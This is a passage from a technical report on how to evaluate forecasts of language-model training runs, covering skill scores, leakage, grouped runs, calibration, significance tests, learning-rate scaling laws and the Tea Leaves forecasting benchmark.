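| Linear drift in log-odds | 12.3% | 1.76 | −0.17 |
| Linear drift | 11.0% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Damped trend, $\phi = 0.8$ | 10.4% | 0.06 | 0.96 |

This one case is very weak evidence for the trend forecasts. If the tester sampled 1,000 independent responses, the final reading has a standard error of nearly 1 percentage point. If the reading had been 9.5%, linear drift would have missed by 1.5 points and persistence by 0.5, giving linear drift a skill of −2.0. The damped trend is near-perfect because its value of $\phi$ was chosen to fit a known answer. As Hewamalage and colleagues note, no method can beat persistence on a true random walk except by luck, but some will appear to on a small sample.

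Their tutorial also warns against judging forecasts from a plot. A persistence forecast updated at every step traces the real curve one step late. It looks excellent because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves rather than the vertical gap, which is the error.

Judging a forecasting method fairly takes many cases, and the result depends on how they are combined. Skill can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so one very bad forecast can dominate a plain average. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of forecasts for 682 public training runs, instead takes the geometric mean of the error ratios. In its example, a forecast has a quarter of persistence's error on one run and one and a half times its error on another. The geometric mean of the ratios is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1.5} = 0.61$, so the skill is 0.39. Adding up the errors first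 would give 0.125. With the geometric mean, halving the error on one run offsets doubling it on another. This is reasonable for comparing runs on different scales, but it penalises large misses less heavily.

The score is undefined when persistence is exactly right, because the formula then divides by zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore excluded 17 of the benchmark's 150 reinforcement-learning runs for every method. Given only the early curve, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly forecast no change at all on 16 of those runs and Claude Opus 5 on 4. The skill scores do not reflect that difference, although a developer may need to know that nothing will change. One alternative is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which OTexts' *Further reading* traces to a 2006 paper by Hyndman and Koehler. It divides by the average error of persistence within the past data, so it can still be calculated when the future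 is flat. But if the series was steady in the past and jumps just after the forecast begins, every method scores very badly.

A forecaster can show positive skill without foreseeing a change. In the earlier example of a steady true rate of 10% measured on 400 responses, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The error of a persistence forecast combines the noise in the last reading with the noise in the one it predicts, so its standard deviation is 2.1 points. Forecasting with the average of six past readings reduces this to 1.6 points, a skill of 0.24 over persistence, even though the true rate doesn't change. A test should therefore include the historical mean or a smoothed level as a baseline alongside persistence.

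### Forecasting from several points in the past

One way to get more cases from a single run is rolling-origin evaluation. The tester picks an early checkpoint as the origin, hides everything after it, makes the forecast, scores it, moves the origin forward and repeats. For the flattery series, forecasting one checkpoint ahead gives these errors in points:

| Last checkpoint seen | Next reading | Persistence | Linear drift | Smoothing | Mean |
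|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 9% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Average error | | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| Skill | | 0 | 0.38 | −0.73 | −1.20 |

Linear drift still does best, but by a smaller margin than in the single case. The developer wanted forecasts two checkpoints ahead. The first six readings allow only three forecast origins at that horizon, and linear drift has a skill of 0.71 over them. Testers should score each horizon separately, because a method that does well one step ahead may do badly ten steps ahead.

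The forecaster can use all the data before each origin (an expanding window) or only the most recent data (a rolling window). Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the expanding window for short series. A rolling window may help if the start of a run, when the learning rate is still rising, has little in common with the rest.

Information from after the origin can easily enter the forecast, which is called leakage. Suppose a tester smooths the flattery series before starting, replacing each reading with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The smoothed value at checkpoint 5 is then $(7+8+9)/3 = 8$, which depends on the 9 that the forecaster is supposed to predict. The tester has to redo any smoothing or rescaling at each origin, using only the data available by then.

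Descriptions of a training run can also leak information from later in the run. Zhao and colleagues told forecasters the shape of the learning-rate schedule for each of 232 community runs, and they determined that shape from complete logs. Logs cut off at the forecasters' 20% mark would have given a different shape for 118 of the runs.

The choice of test runs also uses knowledge of the future, because the benchmark's reinforcement-learning set contains only runs that completed at least 98% of their budget. A developer who sees cheating rise may stop the run early, which would exclude it from the set. The scores therefore apply only to runs that people chose to finish.

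### Keeping related runs on the same side

Forecasters that learn from past runs are fitted to some runs and tested on others. Assigning runs to these two sets at random is a mistake, because developers rarely train one run alone. They launch sweeps in which twenty runs may differ only in the learning rate, and they branch several runs from one checkpoint. Branches from the same checkpoint share their whole history up to that point, so if one is used for fitting and another for testing, the test includes data the forecaster was fitted to.

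Zhao and colleagues traced which runs continued, restarted or branched off others, and kept each connected group on one side. They also identified sweeps, for some sources by replacing every number in a run's name with a placeholder, so that runs differing only in width or learning rate got the same label. They then tested two forecasters with and without runs from the test run's own sweep on the training side. One was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the five past runs with the most similar early curves and averages what they did next. The other was NCPL, a neural network that reads a run's settings and, in this version, its early curve. On pretraining and fine-tuning runs their skill fell sharply:

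| | Sweep seen | Sweep held out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| NCPL | 0.79 | 0.28 |

Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall. One group of 100 test runs came from a single sweep, which also supplied 69 of the 71 training runs of that kind. Removing the sweep left the nearest-neighbour method with two examples, and its average error rose from 0.004 to 0.214, worse than persistence at 0.097. NCPL's results also varied each time it was trained. It scored 0.46 when the researchers removed the test run's entire source, which should have been harder than removing only the sweep. For some groups of test runs, these two versions of NCPL had identical training data and differed only by chance. Averaging their errors on those groups brought the two scores to 0.37 and 0.39. The cleanest comparison is on pretraining runs from Marin, an open training project, because removing a sweep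 there still left many other runs. The nearest-neighbour error on those runs rose from 0.105 to 0.165.

Whether to hold out the whole sweep when testing a forecaster depends on how people will use it. A laboratory that has finished nineteen runs of a sweep and wants to predict the twentieth may fairly use the nineteen, so the relevant score is the higher one, from the test in which the forecaster has seen other runs from the same sweep. If the next run uses a new recipe, the relevant score is the lower one, from the test that holds out the whole sweep. The first test is misleading when the other runs in the sweep would not have finished by the time someone needed the forecast.

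No definition of "related" catches every link between training and test runs. In a later experiment, Zhao and colleagues found 22 records linked to test runs in two of their training collections. Retraining without those records changed skill on loss curves by at most 0.022. But under a broader definition that included shared families and aliases, 462 of the 918 runs in their smallest collection were connected to a test run.

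### New models, new datasets and a frozen test

Testing forecasts about fine-tuning is more complicated because each case combines a model with a dataset. If a tester holds out random combinations, nearly every model and dataset in the test also appears in the forecaster's training data. The forecaster can then do well by learning which models are generally prone to bad behaviour, or which datasets tend to cause it, but may still fail on a new model fine-tuned on a new dataset.

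*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a benchmark with 17 models and 32 fine-tuning datasets, reserves the five most capable models for the test and computes average failure rates only from weaker models and datasets outside the test. This considerably reduces the data available for training and testing. Suppose a tester reserves 5 of 17 models and 8 of 32 datasets. Of the 544 combinations, 288 have neither a reserved model nor a reserved dataset and can be used for training, and only 40 have both. The other 216 have one but not the other. The tester can't use them for training, but can use them to find out whether new models or new datasets cause more of the error.

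The tester should freeze the test set before running any forecaster. Zhao and colleagues did this with content hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone edits the files. Freezing prevents people from quietly dropping awkward runs after seeing the scores. It doesn't help if the forecaster is a language model that has already read the results during its own training. For this reason, Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, calls for live evaluation on questions whose answers do not exist yet.

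The error bars also have to account for the grouping of runs. Suppose a forecaster is tested on 20 runs, five from each of four sweeps, and the runs within a sweep behave almost identically. Its skill is 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2 on the four sweeps, an average of 0.35. Treating the 20 runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.10, which makes the forecaster look clearly useful. The standard error rises to 0.24 when each sweep counts as one case, which leaves only weak evidence that the forecaster is useful.

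The bootstrap is a general way to do this. The tester draws whole groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. With only four groups, even this interval tends to be too narrow.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

Absolute error suits a single number. A developer may instead want the probability of an event, for example that flattery will exceed 10% at the eighth checkpoint. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

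$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2.$$

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if flattery exceeds 10% and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from answering 70%, 0.25 from answering 50%, and 0.30 from answering 100%.

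For ranges, forecasters often give quantiles. The 90% quantile is a value $q$ that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. The pinball loss for a quantile at level $\tau$ is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

If the forecast 90% quantile $q$ is 12% and the reading is 10.5%, the loss is $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$. If the reading is 14%, the loss is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Each point above the quantile adds nine times as much loss as a point below it, so the forecaster minimizes expected loss by placing $q$ where only a tenth of outcomes exceed it. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error.

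Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many cases. Among 50 independent forecasts of 20%, the observed share has a standard error of 5.7 points, so anything from about 9 to 31% is compatible with perfect calibration. The equivalent check for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. On the benchmark's reinforcement-learning runs, the 80% intervals of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 69% of the outcomes and were too narrow, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol contained 85%. A forecaster that gives every run the average failure rate is perfectly calibrated if that average holds, but it can't tell which runs are more likely to fail.

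AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well risk scores separate runs where an event happens from runs where it doesn't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen run from the first group has a higher score than a randomly chosen run from the second. Suppose the model later cheats in two runs, with risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and stays honest in three, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cheating run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

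A report needs both AUROC and calibration, because dividing every risk score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the event is, so it can make a monitor for rare events look more practical than it would be. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 go wrong, and an alarm goes off for 8 of them and for a fifth of the other 990. The developer gets 206 alarms, of which 198 are false.

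### Testing whether one forecaster is better

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for comparing two forecasters in 1995. For each of $n$ forecasts, the tester subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's to get a difference $D_i$, then divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar D}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}}.$$

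Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. The covariances matter because forecasts several steps ahead overlap. An unexpected change at checkpoint 7 causes errors in both the two-step forecast made at 5 and the one made at 6. In a long series, the usual threshold of 1.96 applies.

In the flattery series, linear drift had a smaller error than persistence in three of the four one-step forecasts, by 0.5, 1 and 1 points, and a larger error in the other, by 1 point. On average, its error was 0.375 points smaller. With the usual correction for small samples, the test statistic is 0.79, below the 3.18 needed for significance with four forecasts, so the test can't distinguish the two methods.

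Short series also make the variance harder to estimate at longer horizons, because the tester has to estimate more covariances from fewer forecasts. The estimated variance can come out negative. With eight forecasts two steps ahead, the correction shrinks the statistic by about a fifth, so the uncorrected value has to reach 2.9 to be significant.

The test also assumes that the differences keep the same average and variance over time, which is doubtful if the learning rate falls halfway through the run. A test on one run supports conclusions only about that run, however many checkpoints it uses. A claim about runs in general requires averaging the differences within each independent group and then comparing those averages across groups.

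### Choosing the best of many forecasters

The comparisons so far have used forecasters chosen in advance. In practice, people try many, and the best score overstates that forecaster's real skill on average because part of its lead is luck. Kaplan's largest drifts shrank on new questions for the same reason. With the standard error of 0.24 from the four-sweep example, the best of 20 independent forecasters with no real skill would show a skill of about 0.45 on average.

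A test often includes more forecasters than it appears to, because every value of $\phi$ in the damped trend is another forecaster. A value of 0.82 would have matched the flattery reading of 10.5% almost exactly. The choice of error measure adds more options. Zhao and colleagues ranked 26 methods in ten comparisons, using four measures. The four rankings were broadly similar, but they had the same top three methods in only three of the ten comparisons. They also note that picking the best trained method separately for each group of runs, after seeing the results, makes trained methods look better than they are.

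Finance has dealt with this problem for decades, because anyone can test thousands of trading rules on the same price history (a backtest). Thomas and colleagues took the idea of backtesting language-model scores from there, and cite two of the main works on its dangers. In the first, from 2000, the econometrician Halbert White proposed a "reality check" that tests the winner against the luck of the whole field. For forecasts of training runs it would work like this:

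1. Compute every forecaster's average advantage over persistence, including the forecasters that did badly.
2. Resample the independent groups many times. In each resample, measure how far each forecaster's average moves from its original value, and record the largest upward move.
3. Compare the winner's original advantage with those largest moves. If chance alone often produces a move that big, the win is not convincing.

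The check works only if the list of forecasters is complete. Leaving out the failed attempts makes the winner look better than it is.

The second work, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017) by David Bailey and three co-authors, measures how well choosing a forecaster by its past results works. The method cuts the history into blocks, say eight, and considers all 70 ways of picking four. Each time, it finds the best forecaster on the four chosen blocks and checks how that forecaster ranks on the other four. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which it ranks in the bottom half on those other blocks. A figure near 50% means that doing best on one half of the history gives no information about rank on the other. However, all the blocks come from the same history, so a low figure does not show that the chosen forecaster will do well if later runs behave differently.

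The simplest remedy is to divide the runs into three sets, one for fitting the forecasters, one for choosing among them, and one for testing the chosen forecaster once the choice is final. If the developer sees a poor result on the third set, adjusts the method and tests it there again, the new result is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the set has influenced the choice of method. With few independent sweeps, a three-way split may leave too few in each set. It is then safer to choose one or two simple forecasters in advance, along with their parameters, the horizon and the error measure.

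New runs are the best protection against overfitting, because nobody could have tuned a method to them. Zhao and colleagues trained a forecaster, then scored it without changes on 129 runs that new owners had created since. A developer can do the same with little effort by writing down a forecast before each run ends and keeping the wrong forecasts in the record.

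## Predicting the rest of a training run from its beginning

The loss is the easiest part of a training run to forecast. Training software logs it at every step, and in pretraining it usually falls along a smooth curve. Developers can use forecasts of the loss to stop unpromising runs early. These forecasts would also help predict flattery or cheating if behaviour followed the loss closely, but there is much less evidence that it does.

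### Why the learning rate matters

With a constant learning rate, the loss after $s$ steps roughly follows a power law:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,s^{-\alpha}.$$

$L_0$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and $\alpha$ determines how fast the remaining gap closes. If $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the gap takes four times as many steps. Loss is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms. A loss of 2.8 nats means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was $e^{-2.8}$, or about 6%.

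Most developers raise the learning rate during a short warmup and later lower it (called decay or annealing). A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually, following half a cosine wave, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss by more than the power law predicts. While the rate is high, noisy updates push the weights back and forth along directions in which the loss rises steeply, which keeps the loss higher. In *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) compare training to going down a slide while swinging between its walls. The descent follows the power law, and the swinging shrinks as the learning rate falls.

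This extra fall doesn't show in the early curve, so a power law fitted to that curve predicts too high a final loss. Older laws, such as the Chinchilla law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, avoid the problem by using only the final losses of runs that completed the same kind of schedule, but a laboratory must then pay for a whole run to get each data point.

### A law with a term for decay

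Tissue and colleagues replace the step count with a sum of learning rates and add a term for decay:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2.$$

If $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, then

$$S_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i, \qquad m_i = \lambda m_{i-1} + (\eta_{i-1}-\eta_i), \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s} m_i.$$

$S_1$ approximates the total distance the weights have moved, so a step at half the learning rate counts for half as much. $S_2$ measures learning-rate decay by summing a quantity $m_i$ over the run. Each cut in the learning rate adds to $m_i$, which shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ at every step. The constant $C$ converts $S_2$ into a reduction in loss.

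The running quantity is needed because the loss responds to changes in the learning rate with a delay. Tissue and colleagues lowered the learning rate over periods of 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again. The loss kept falling for some time after the rate began to rise, and the delay was longer when the rate had fallen steeply. They set $\lambda$ to 0.999, which gives a memory of roughly 1,000 steps.

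Their fitted law for a model with 594 million weights was

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2.$$

Take three runs of 20,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. The first keeps that rate throughout, which gives $S_1 = 20{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 4$ and $S_2 = 0$. The second lowers it in a straight line to zero over the last 4,000 steps, and the third does so over the last 100. The law gives these losses:

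| Schedule | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Loss at step 16,000 | Loss at step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.00 | 0 | 2.854 | 2.828 |
| Decay over the last 4,000 steps | 3.60 | 0.151 | 2.854 | 2.778 |
| Decay over the last 100 steps | 3.99 | 0.010 | 2.854 | 2.824 |

The three curves are identical for the first 16,000 steps. In the last fifth of the run, the long decay lowers the loss by 0.076, almost three times as much as the constant rate. The constant-rate run would need about 34,000 steps to reach the same loss. The short decay has little effect because the run ends before the loss has had time to fall.

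Tissue and colleagues fitted the four constants to the loss curves of two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. The law predicted full loss curves for 60,000-step runs under other schedules with a mean error of about 0.2%. One of those schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither of the fitted runs did. An error of 0.2% is about 0.006 nats here, a ninth of the 0.05 nats that separate the first two runs in the table.

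The law still can't forecast a decay from the beginning of one run. While the learning rate is constant, $S_2$ is zero and any value of $C$ fits equally well, however many steps the forecaster has seen. The value has to come from another run with the same model size, data, peak learning rate and batch size, in which the rate fell. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses the same decay term for models trained on text and images, and lets the term's size vary with the mixture of data. When text was scarce, decay made up a substantial part of the resulting deficit in text loss. A value of $C$ from one mixture may therefore be wrong for another.

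### The multi-power law

Under Tissue and colleagues' law, the benefit of a sudden cut in the learning rate arrives quickly. With $\lambda = 0.999$, half of it comes within 693 steps and 99% within about 4,600. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found that the real benefit keeps growing slowly for much longer. Their law is

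$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t)+S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\;G\!\left(\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)\right),$$

$$G(x) = 1-(1+Cx)^{-\beta}.$$

- $S_1(t)+S_W$ is the sum of learning rates so far. $S_W$ is the part from the warmup, and $t$ counts steps after it.
- $\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k$ is the cut in the learning rate at step $k$, and $B$ converts it into the largest reduction in loss that the cut can bring.
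- $S_k(t)$ is the sum of learning rates from step $k$ onwards, which measures how much training has followed the cut.
- $G$ is the share of the cut's benefit that has arrived. It starts near 0 and approaches 1.
- The factor $\eta_k^{-\gamma}$ adjusts the speed of arrival to the size of the new learning rate.

Luo and colleagues built the law by comparing runs that had the same sum of learning rates but different schedules. They began with one sudden cut, then tried several, and then treated any smooth decay as a long series of tiny cuts. In the first of these experiments, they set $\beta$ to 0.4. Reaching 50% of the benefit then takes about 5 units of training, measured in $1/C$, and reaching 90% takes about 315, or 68 times as much. If the benefit approached its limit exponentially, reaching 90% would take only 3.3 times as much training as reaching 50%.

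They fitted the constants to three curves, a constant and a cosine schedule of 24,000 steps each and a 16,000-step run with one cut to 30% of the peak. The test runs included warmup-stable-decay schedules, cuts of other sizes, and constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps. Luo and colleagues also fitted the earlier law for comparison:

| Model size (weights) | Earlier law, mean error | Earlier law, worst error | Multi-power law, mean error | Multi-power law, worst error |
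|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14% | 0.47% | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.22% | 0.94% | 0.13% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.25% | 1.00% | 0.19% | 0.70% |

The newer multi-power law is more accurate than the earlier law at every size, though the gain at 25 million weights is small and the comparison comes from Luo and colleagues, who proposed the newer law. Both laws take much less computing to fit than a Chinchilla-style law. To predict the final loss of a 128,000-step run, Luo and colleagues fitted a Chinchilla-style law to the end points of six cosine runs, and the multi-power law to two full curves of 24,000 steps. The multi-power law took about a fifth of the computing and had less than a third of the error.

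The predictions became less accurate as the peak learning rate rose, and they deviated slightly over long horizons. The paper suggests that these errors may come from its simplifications, such as treating the benefit of a learning-rate cut as independent of the schedule before it. The test runs also kept the same data throughout, unlike Olmo 3, whose data changed between pretraining and midtraining.

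### Extrapolating the curve alone

Many forecasters have neither a comparable run nor a record of the schedule. They can fit a formula to the early curve and extend it, but several formulas may fit the beginning equally well and then diverge. A Bayesian forecaster therefore starts with a broad collection of possible curves, called a prior, and gives more weight to those that match the observed part. The spread of the weighted curves gives the range of the forecast.

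Tobias Domhan and colleagues did this in 2015 with mixtures of standard growth curves. They explored the possibilities by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that draws many random samples, which made each forecast slow. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, moved the work into a neural network, LC-PFN, which they trained in advance on synthetic curves. Training repeats three steps:

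1. Draw a random curve by mixing three shapes and adding noise. The shapes are a power law $c - a\,t^{-\alpha}$, a logarithmic curve $c - a/\ln(t+1)$, and a curve that approaches its limit roughly exponentially. Discard the result if it leaves the range from 0 to 1 or doesn't end higher than it began.
2. Hide everything after a random point.
3. Have the network divide its probability for a later value among 1,000 intervals, and penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one.

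Suppose that, of all synthetic curves with a certain beginning, 30% later fall in a particular interval. The network gets the lowest average penalty by giving that interval a probability of 30%. With enough training, its output approximates the Bayesian answer, and it can forecast a new curve in a single pass. Adriaensen and colleagues tested LC-PFN on 20,000 real learning curves from 53 datasets and report that it was more accurate than MCMC and over 10,000 times faster. Using its forecasts to stop runs early made the search for a good model two to six times faster on 45 of the datasets.

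LC-PFN's probabilities are reliable only if real curves resemble the synthetic ones. All the synthetic curves follow standard growth shapes, and the network receives no information about the learning rate. On 350 language-model runs that Zhao and colleagues assembled, LC-PFN's 80% ranges contained only 53% of the outcomes.

### Tea Leaves

Tea Leaves, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, compares curve fitters with language models on 682 real runs. These include 150 runs each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly from large open projects, and 232 community runs that 184 authors had uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models. A forecaster receives the first 20% of the loss or reward curve, usually as ten averages, and predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the value at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the planned run. Language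 models also receive the run's settings, a description and extracts from the training code.

These are the skill scores of the median forecasts, with persistence at 0:

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

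On pretraining runs, there was no statistically significant difference between LC-PFN and the two language models, although LC-PFN's input is only ten numbers. Fitting a single power law did worse than LC-PFN, with a skill of 0.44 against 0.62 on pretraining and fine-tuning together. The language models improved on LC-PFN most on runs where LC-PFN did badly. On the quarter of loss curves that LC-PFN forecast best, the language models' errors were 1.35 to 1.71 times as large as LC-PFN's.

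The language models also needed less of the curve. On a subset of 100 loss curves, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 after seeing the first 10% of the run, while LC-PFN had 0.18. Here Zhao and colleagues always measured skill against the last value at the 20% mark, so forecasts made at 10% were compared with a later reading than any they had used.

Reward curves in reinforcement learning are so noisy that a forecast that just repeats the last value is hard to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol at forecasting fine-tuning runs but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning runs because it kept predicting improvement. In 49% of its forecasts, the predicted reward went outside the full range of the actual reward.

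The community runs were hard to forecast mainly because their logs were sparse and noisy. A window covering 2% of a run held a median of 7 logged values, against 59 in the other sets. Zhao and colleagues thinned the well-logged curves to match and added noise, then measured how closely the best smooth curve, chosen in hindsight, could fit them. These changes reproduced 95% of the difference in fit between the two groups. Removing the names of models and datasets changed the error by at most 4%, so documentation mattered much less.

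### Runs that fail

A developer may care more about whether a run will fail than about its exact final loss. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. The failures included collapsing rewards, jumps in the loss from which the run never recovered, and values that became infinite or undefined.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both separated failing from healthy runs with an AUROC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the planned run away. When it was 10% away, their AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.67, respectively. LC-PFN did no better than chance at any distance, since it was trained on smooth growth curves and has little basis for predicting a collapse.

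In a more realistic test, each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. With false alarms on one in five healthy runs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures and Claude Opus 5 caught 29%. Decision trees trained on simple statistics of the curve caught 41%. One threshold rule caught 51%, but it used the same quantity that had defined 38 of the failures.

Stopping a run at every alarm would be a poor policy. The decision trees saved an average of 20% of the planned training per failed run, but their false alarms cut 17% from the average healthy run. At those rates, they would cut more training from healthy runs than from failed ones unless nearly half of all runs failed.

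### What improves a forecast

Giving the forecasting model data from related runs improved its predictions most. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs. For each of 125 questions about pretraining and fine-tuning, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings, excluding the test run's own sweep. This reduced the error by 39% (95% interval 24 to 53%). Randomly chosen runs reduced it by only 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the gain came from similarity. A database of 17 runs also gave no clear gain, because it seldom contained a close match. Providing similar runs more than doubled the error on 11 to 16% of the questions.

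Giving the models tools helped much less. Zhao and colleagues let the two models open files and run Python for up to twenty turns, and in one version also search the literature and public code. Claude Opus 5's skill score on fine-tuning rose by 0.09 with files and Python alone and by 0.11 with search added. Its other scores stayed within 0.07 of those from a single answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. Running the models as agents cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single call.

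Adding a run's settings, description and code to its curve raised Claude Opus 5's forecasting skill on reinforcement learning runs from 0.33 to 0.43, but lowered it by 0.19 on fine-tuning runs. The added text helped most when warmup filled at least half of the visible curve, where it cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third. A flat curve during warmup can look like a run that has finished learning, and the settings show that it has not.

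The models usually seem to use the text only to recognize the kind of run. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a run's text with text from another run of the same source and stage, GPT-5.6 Sol's error hardly changed. The models were much better at matching two finished curves to two sets of settings, which the strongest did correctly 82 to 86% of the time. But when the researchers matched using forecasts made from the first 20% of each run, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

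A change that takes effect later in the run is harder to predict, because the early curve can't show it. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model 72 times, with three learning rates, two lengths of final decay, and six random seeds. In half the runs, a code change froze the embeddings (the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers) from step 150. Neither the freeze nor the final decay affected the first 20% of training.

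From a description of the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both correctly named the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs that differed in the code change. Choosing the run that was ahead 20% of the way through training was right in 46% of those pairs. The 36 pairs are weaker evidence than 36 different changes would be, because they all test whether a model knows that freezing part of a network early hurts it. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the effect, which is more impressive. It predicted that the loss would increase by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116 nats. On 33 pairs that differed in the length of the final decay, Claude Opus 5 was right in 73%, while choosing the run that was ahead was right in 45%.

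The decay pairs pose the same problem the schedule-aware laws address, but Tea Leaves doesn't compare a language model's predictions with those of the laws. The laws require the shape of the schedule, and Tea Leaves has no record of it for any of its pretraining or fine-tuning runs. A direct comparison would show whether a language model's general knowledge of decay can replace the one or two extra curves the laws need.

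Forecasters can also be trained on past runs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with two billion weights on 918 logged runs, and it scored 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning, close to the much larger language models. On reinforcement learning, its skill was negative. On the 129 later runs by new owners, it scored 0.72, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored 0.74 and an ensemble of decision trees scored slightly higher, at 0.76. The best smooth curve fitted in hindsight reached 0.90, so some of the remaining error is noise that no smooth forecast could remove. Scores for trained forecasters also depend on whether they were trained on runs from the test run's own sweep. This is part of the reason NCPL's score fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when that sweep was withheld.

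A forecast that ranks runs correctly can be useful even if its predicted final values are inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten pretraining sweeps, with 85 runs in total, and continued only the run in each sweep that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, the chosen run's final loss exceeded the best run's by no more than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs in the sweep. Keeping the runs that were ahead 20% of the way through training required at least 50% more training to do equally well. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than keeping the runs that were ahead.

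### From loss to behaviour

Tea Leaves measures forecasts of the loss and the reward, and a developer who wants to know how often a model will flatter users or cheat needs a further step. The case for taking that step is that models with a lower loss generally perform better on tests. Luo and colleagues used their law to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, and trained a model with it. The real loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than with a cosine schedule, and scores rose on five of six tests:

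| Test | Cosine schedule | Optimized schedule | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 46.54% | 48.71% | +2.17 |
| C3 (reading comprehension in Chinese) | 48.44% | 50.30% | +1.86 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 52.71% | 53.79% | +1.08 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 37.12% | 37.74% | +0.62 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 43.56% | 44.09% | +0.53 |
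| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 65.13% | 65.07% | −0.06 |

The comparison covers only one pair of schedules, and the scores have no error bars. The RTE result is 149 correct answers out of 277 instead of 146, and both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The largest gain was on LAMBADA, which tests next-word prediction and so measures nearly the same thing as the loss. The table supports the modest claim that a better loss tends to improve ability on ordinary language tasks. None of the six tests measures flattery, refusal or cheating.

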